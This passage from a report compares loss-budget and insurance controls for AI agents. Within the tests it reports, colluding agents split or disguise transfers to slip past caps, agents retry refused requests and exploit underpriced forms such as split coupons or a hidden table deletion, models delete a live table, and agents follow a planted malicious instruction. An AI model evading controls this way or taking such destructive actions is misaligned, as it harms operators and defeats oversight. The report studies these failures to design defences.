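| 5 | An agent pays a supplier twice, losing $9,000 | $9,000 | $21,000 |
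| 7 | The supplier returns $6,000 | $3,000 | $27,000 |
| 8 | An agent orders $9,500 of unusable stock | $12,500 | $17,500 |
| 10 | An agent sends $8,000 in refunds to the wrong accounts | $20,500 | $9,500 |

In week 10 the agents lose the authority to pay without approval. If minor mistakes have cost another $9,000 by then, a single budget for all losses would still have $70,500 left, and the agents would keep paying without approval despite three serious incidents in six weeks.

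During the pause, the agents prepare payments and staff approve each one, so work doesn't pile up as it would in a complete freeze. The agents get their authority back once engineers have found the cause and replayed the incident to check the fix, and once the largest possible loss again fits within the remaining budget.

The retailer can meet the last condition by waiting. It counts losses over the latest 13 weeks instead of over a calendar quarter, because otherwise the agents could use up one budget in the last week of March and another in the first week of April. The incident from week 5 drops out of the count in week 18, which raises the remaining budget to $12,500. But if manual approval costs $1,000 per working day, eight weeks of it would cost $40,000, more than the whole budget for serious incidents.

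Reducing the possible loss is cheaper. With a daily cap of $4,000 instead of $5,000, the agents could lose at most $8,000 before someone stopped them, which is less than the remaining $9,500. They can go back to work on the lower cap as soon as the fix passes its test, and return to $5,000 a day in week 18 if nothing else has gone wrong.

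## Tests of loss budgets built for agents

The retailer's loss budget depended on people noticing a fault within two days. Three research designs from 2026 instead price an agent's actions and use that price to decide whether the agent may go ahead. Their creators have tested them mostly in simulations and on recordings of earlier runs.

### A shared account for irreversible losses

The irreversibility budget, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, limits the combined residual loss of all the agents that work for one owner. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler place it in the software that carries out the agents' actions, where the agents can't alter it. Each action goes through four steps:

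1. A pricing service looks up the type of action and estimates how much loss could remain after every refund or repair. The charge is a high quantile of that estimate, such as the loss that 95% of similar actions stay below.
2. The system adds the charge to the running balances of the agent, its workflow and the owner. If any balance would exceed its limit, the system refuses the action or refers it to a person.
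3. Otherwise the system reserves the charge on all three accounts at once, so that two agents can't spend the same allowance. Only then does the action go ahead.
4. The system later confirms the charge, or refunds it if someone cancels or successfully reverses the action.

The allowance renews after a set period. If the system can't identify an action, it applies the highest charge among the types the action might belong to.

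The charge is a value at risk, so at the 95% level it leaves out any disaster with a chance below 5%. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose value at risk because operators know it, and they noted that the design would also work with other measures. CVaR would be the safer choice for rare disasters.

### Fifty purchasing agents

In the main simulation, fifty purchasing agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company can tolerate an unrecovered loss of $250,000. A typical order is worth about $15,000. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the 95% charge is based on a recovery of only 48%. A $20,000 order therefore has an expected loss of $5,000 and a charge of $10,400.

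For most of the simulation's 1,000 time steps, the agents rarely order anything. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying attractive to all of them at once for 50 steps. At the stated rates, the fleet proposes about 24 orders in the calm steps and 125 in the burst.

With only the cap on each order, the loss exceeded the tolerance in all 300 simulated runs and averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance, although every order had passed its own check. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance, so the 95% upper limit on the chance of exceeding it is 1.3%. The average loss settled at about $120,000, or 0.48 of the tolerance, because the budget is used up once orders total about $481,000 and the company loses a quarter of that on average.

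With individual caps, a fleet of a thousand agents lost 48 times the tolerance. The tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the fleet grew twentyfold, so the overshoot grew twentyfold too. The shared budget still kept the loss at about 48% of the tolerance.

An operator could instead divide the tolerance equally, giving each of fifty agents $5,000. But a typical $15,000 order carries a charge of $7,800, so most agents couldn't place even one. A shared account avoids this because an agent can use allowance that others don't need.

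The shared account also limits deliberate evasion. In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces smaller than the cap. Individual caps let all of it through, while the shared budget stopped it at $459,000. Limiting each participant to 5% of the budget reduced the amount transferred to $200,000.

### Stopping after the loss

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. A drawdown stop works the same way, so this test is the most direct evidence on whether one can protect an operator during a run.

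| Control | Final loss as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Cap on each order only | 2.4 |
| Circuit breaker, losses seen 50 steps late | 2.2 |
| Circuit breaker, losses seen at once | 1.03 |
| Shared budget | 0.48 |

The delayed breaker prevented very little, because the burst also lasted 50 steps and ended before the breaker acted. The final loss is roughly the loss when the breaker trips plus the loss per step times the delay. In this simulation the burst costs about $10,000 a step. With a ten-step delay, the breaker would have to trip at about $150,000 to keep the final loss near $250,000. With a 50-step delay, a breaker that trips during the burst can't keep the loss within the tolerance at any threshold, because the burst alone costs about $500,000.

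When losses were observed instantly, the breaker overshot by only 3%, because each order is small compared with the tolerance. It also allowed about twice as much purchasing as the budget did, because it counts actual losses instead of cautious estimates. So a drawdown stop can be the better control when losses are small and visible immediately. But the loss in this simulation is what remains after recovery, and a real company wouldn't know that figure until its suppliers had answered its refund requests.

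A single irreversible action leaves a breaker nothing to prevent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a disaster that happens in an instant at a constant rate $\Lambda$. Its probability over a period $T$ is

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$$

An event with a 1% chance of happening each month has an 11% chance of happening at least once in a year. Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula, so the only remedy is to lower the rate, for example by removing the agent's permission to take the action. Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, use this to explain why trading desks check hard limits before sending an order. The result follows from their assumption that no control can react before the event is complete. That assumption fits the nine-second PocketOS deletion well but a slow run of bad purchases poorly.

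### Refused work and wrong charges

A budget equal to the tolerance allowed all ordinary orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders in it. This used up the budget, so ordinary work also stalled until the budget renewed. Letting a person approve a limited number of extra actions restored ordinary work after the burst to 93%, but added $75,000 in approved exposure.

The simulation counts refused orders but doesn't measure their value. If the supplier's price was about to rise, refusing 86% of the burst could cost the company a lot. A budget of twice the tolerance let more orders through, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

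These results also assume correct charges. When the charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When they were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed purchasing went ahead. An operator would notice the refusals quickly, but might not notice the low charges until losses occurred. In another test, colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, which let them move $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

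The charges can also become wrong during a run. In one version of the simulation, the price alert reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if suppliers refused cancellations during a shortage. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the account still appeared within its limit. If the company recovered only 25% of the $481,000 of orders in a full account, it would lose $361,000.

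Raising the charges as soon as the burst began would have solved this. But with a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than leaving the charges unchanged. A budget that relies on repricing during an emergency therefore has the same problem as the circuit breaker.

### When agents fail together

The price alert is an invented example, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for shared triggers in 38,452 recorded agent runs. Some came from a security test in which agents with different tasks read a resource containing the same malicious instruction. On average, 84% of the runs that shared an instruction took the same outside action. In the customer-service runs, agents with the same task also tended to take the same outside actions, but this is weaker evidence because the tasks call for particular actions. Neither test measured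 how much money the agents would have lost together.

Similarity between agents is another possible trigger, besides a malicious instruction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents from different firms may converge on the same strategy without any coordination if their developers used similar models and overlapping data.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate what such a common cause does to a growing fleet. Suppose a shared fault has probability $p$ and costs an average of $M$ per agent, while each agent's separate losses average $\mu$. As the number of agents grows, the CVaR of the average loss per agent approaches

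$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau \to \mu + \frac{pM}{\tau} \qquad (p \le \tau)$$

If a shared fault has a 1% chance of costing $10,000 per agent and separate losses average $500, the mean loss is $600 per agent. The mean loss in the worst 5% of periods is $2,500 per agent, and adding agents doesn't reduce it. Without the shared fault, it would approach $500 as the fleet grew. An operator with a thousand agents therefore needs about $2.5 million to cover the average loss in those periods, but would budget only $0.5 million by assuming that all failures are separate.

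Using several unrelated models reduces the shared fault but may not remove it. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents with different models can develop a common risk if they respond to one another, and do so more strongly under stress. Their examples use illustrative numbers, and they have not estimated how strong these effects are in real fleets.

Charging each action its CVaR would help with correlated losses, but only if the estimates behind the charges include the bad periods. A charge based only on normal recovery rates would still have been too low in the simulated shortage.

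### Pricing an action against a safe default

The Authority Frontier, introduced by Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, measures how much an agent may do with a given amount of reserve capital, the money set aside to cover its losses. It begins by sorting actions into seven classes and fixing a safe default for each:

| Class of action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Reading, adding data, small payments | The action itself, with no charge |
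| Changing existing data | Record the proposed change without applying it |
| Destroying data | Log the proposal |
| Large payments | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
| Commitments to outsiders | Refer the request to a person |

An action's price is a cautious estimate of how much more it could lose than its safe default. Chen calculates it with a time-consistent risk measure, which avoids the plan reversals that plain CVaR can cause.

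The system first calculates how much of the reserve an action would require, without changing anything. If enough remains, the system sets that amount aside and issues a permission for this one action. Otherwise, it carries out the safe default. Just before a permitted action, the system checks that the relevant data haven't changed since the calculation, so permission to delete an empty table doesn't still apply after someone has filled it.

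Reserves that turn out to be unnecessary stay spent, which makes the system more cautious than the irreversibility budget. In return, it offers a guarantee about the whole run. Let $\alpha_s$ be the largest probability that the reserve for action $s$ is too small, given everything that has happened so far. Then

$$P(\text{total losses ever exceed total reserves}) \le \sum_s \alpha_s$$

This holds even if the losses are linked, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the probabilities of the separate failures. Meeting the condition for each action is difficult. To keep the total at 5% over 100 actions, each reserve must be large enough 99.95% of the time. Without assumptions about how the losses are distributed, setting such a reserve takes about 2,000 comparable past actions. Chen did not test whether the reserves meet this condition on new data, leaving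 that for later work.

### How much freedom the reserve buys

For each amount of reserve, the frontier shows what share of the agent's consequential actions the system would allow, usually counting riskier actions more heavily. Chen drew the frontier for four settings. The refund setting is a simulation with five scenarios, and the other three use recorded runs.

| Setting | Reserve that releases half the authority | Average reserve for every priced action | First figure divided by second |
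|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 289 | 520 | 0.56 |
| Retail customer service | 576 | 400 | 1.44 |
| Airline customer service | 1,014 | 1,032 | 0.98 |
| Database work | 6,457 | 9,602 | 0.67 |

The reserve needed to release half the authority varies 22-fold across settings, from 289 to 6,457. One passage puts the database figure above 8,000, but that conflicts with the 55% release reported at 8,000. Chen attributes the order of the settings to how hard their costliest actions are to reverse, but the figures also depend on how large a loss Chen assigned to each action. Dividing by the average reserve for every priced action reduces the spread to 2.6-fold and changes the order, so most of the 22-fold difference comes from the scale of the assumed losses. The raw figures can still help an operator decide how much capital to set aside if the assumed losses are realistic.

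Chen replayed 360 recorded database runs with different reserves. At 6,250, no run destroyed any data and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, 53% of the runs carried out a destructive action and the average loss was $947. The 4% larger reserve quadrupled the loss because it was just enough to cover deleting a table. Near that point, the budget works like an ordinary permission to delete one table, and an operator who rounds it up may grant that permission without meaning to.

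### A live test with three models

Recorded agents can't react to a refusal, so Chen also ran GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini on a real test database. In one task, the agent had to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't. In the other, it had to clean up rows marked as out of date. Each model did each task five times under each setting.

With a reserve of 500, the system prevented all losses in all 30 runs. This shows that it enforced its refusals, but it doesn't test whether the prices were right, because deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359, far more than the system had.

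With a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs, losing $1,350 each time. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five, for an average loss of $540 per run. The reserve was enough to cover each loss, but the system could not detect that the deletion was a mistake. A budget limits how much an agent can lose, but what the agent does within that limit still depends on the model.

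The models also differed in how often they tried again after a refusal. On the table task, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 2.0 further priced proposals and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 1.0. On the row task, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.2 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 2.4. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but an agent that keeps asking has more chances to find a version of the request that the system prices too low.

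Chen's stress tests found two such forms. In the first, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, more than the budget of 500, but ten $50 coupons needed none because each counted as a small payment. The revised rules add up all payments to the same customer and reserve 1.5 times the amount over $50. Seven coupons would still fit within the budget if the system checked them one at a time, so it now calculates the reserve for the whole set before releasing any. In the second form, a command to delete a table was hidden inside a general-purpose database request. This lowered its reserve from 1,000 to 230 until Chen made the system inspect the command itself.

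*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves that splitting an action within one account doesn't lower its total price. An operator could still spread the pieces across several accounts, so *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) requires insurers to combine accounts under common control. It also warns against counting malformed requests as safe refusals, because that would reward unreliable models.

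### Turning action logs into prices

Trace-economic underwriting prices complete runs instead of single actions. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that an insurer can't set a price from the model alone, because the same action may be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. Their method combines the log of a run, called a trace, with the customer's circumstances.

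Fixed rules first sort the logged actions into types, such as reads, writes, payments and deletions. Each action then gets a risk score based on how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens and how clearly the log shows that the agent caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so reading a file scores zero. The scores $r_t$ produce a risk score $R$ for the run and a probability of loss $\hat{p}$:

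$$R = 0.6 \times \text{mean}(r_t) + 0.4 \times \text{average of the worst fifth of } r_t, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3 - 6R}}$$

The rules combine this probability with the customer's potential loss and the insurance terms. The premium is the expected loss plus a charge based on CVaR. An agent's action goes to review if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review.

In a worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then changes a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database change scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues calculate a loss probability of 22% and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus 5% of that loss, 30% of the $18,327 CVaR and a $50 fee. The database change takes the estimated probability above 15%, which triggers a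 review before the change happens.

This calculation uses only the single worst action as the tail, but the published rule uses the worst fifth, which is two actions out of ten. With two actions, the tail average falls from 0.621 to 0.351 and the final loss probability falls to 13%. The estimated loss probability would peak at about 14% when the agent reached the database change, so no review would take place. Whether the method stops the dangerous action depends on the tail level, which matters most in short runs.

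### What log-based prices achieve

Xu and colleagues compared their method with charging every user of a product the same premium. In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 runs, their method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The simulation generated its logs from known failure probabilities, and the risk scores ranked the runs almost perfectly. Real pricing errors would probably be much larger, because the scores were much less informative in 5,000 recorded coding runs. There, they ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

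Better prices alone left the tail of losses unchanged, because a premium only decides who pays. Reviews reduced it in a replay of 1,000 recorded coding runs:

| Review policy | Runs reviewed | CVaR of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Every deletion, database action or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Whenever a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
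| When the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last policy cuts CVaR by 72% with the fewest reviews, but nobody reviewed these runs. The researchers assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent, and the rules that chose which runs to review also assigned the losses, which favours the last policy. In an audit of 300 assigned labels, a reviewer accepted 295 without changes but found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. The audit therefore supports the categories more than the dollar amounts.

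The simulated insurer often ran short of money as well. When premiums included 30% of CVaR, as in the worked example, they covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Including all of CVaR raised that to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. These figures exclude any outside capital.

Signing up more customers doesn't protect an insurer from a fault in a model they share. Xu and colleagues prove that if a common fault has probability $q$ and the insurer holds too little money per customer to pay for it, the chance of ruin stays at least $q$ in the long run, however large the portfolio. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), insurers find such faults harder to cover than hurricanes because a hurricane has an outside trigger and a measurable strength, while a faulty model update can affect every customer at once without either. An operator therefore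 can't assume that insurance will cover the shared failures for which it most needs help.

### Comparing the designs

| | Irreversibility budget | Authority Frontier | Trace-economic underwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it budgets | Residual loss of all agents under one owner in a set period | Reserve for one account, such as a run or a customer | No running total, only a price and a review decision for each run |
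| Who sets the price | A pricing service that uses audited descriptions of each tool | The control system, under a fixed contract | The insurer, using published rules and customer data |
| What it guarantees | Total charges stay within the budget | Losses stay within reserves with a chosen probability, if each reserve is adequate | No limit on losses |
| Main evidence | 300 simulated runs per setting | Simulation, recorded runs and 150 live runs on a test database | Simulated customers and 1,000 recorded coding runs with assigned losses |

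None of these tests took place in a working business, and all used losses that the researchers had assigned or simulated. The evidence is strongest for the accounting. A shared account can keep a fleet's total charges within its limit. In the researchers' speed test, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds, but that test ran on one machine and kept no permanent records, so a system spread over several data centres would be slower.

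The evidence for the prices is much weaker. A company that buys standard goods may have enough refund records to estimate its residual losses, but it is unlikely to have 2,000 comparable cases of an agent deleting a live database, so no method based on past data can price that action reliably.

An operator could test the charges without refusing any work by recording the charge for each action and comparing it with actual losses a few months later. This would reveal charges that are consistently too low for common actions. It wouldn't show how agents respond to refusals, which depended on both the model and the task in Chen's live test. For that, the operator would also need a trial with refusals switched on and a small budget.
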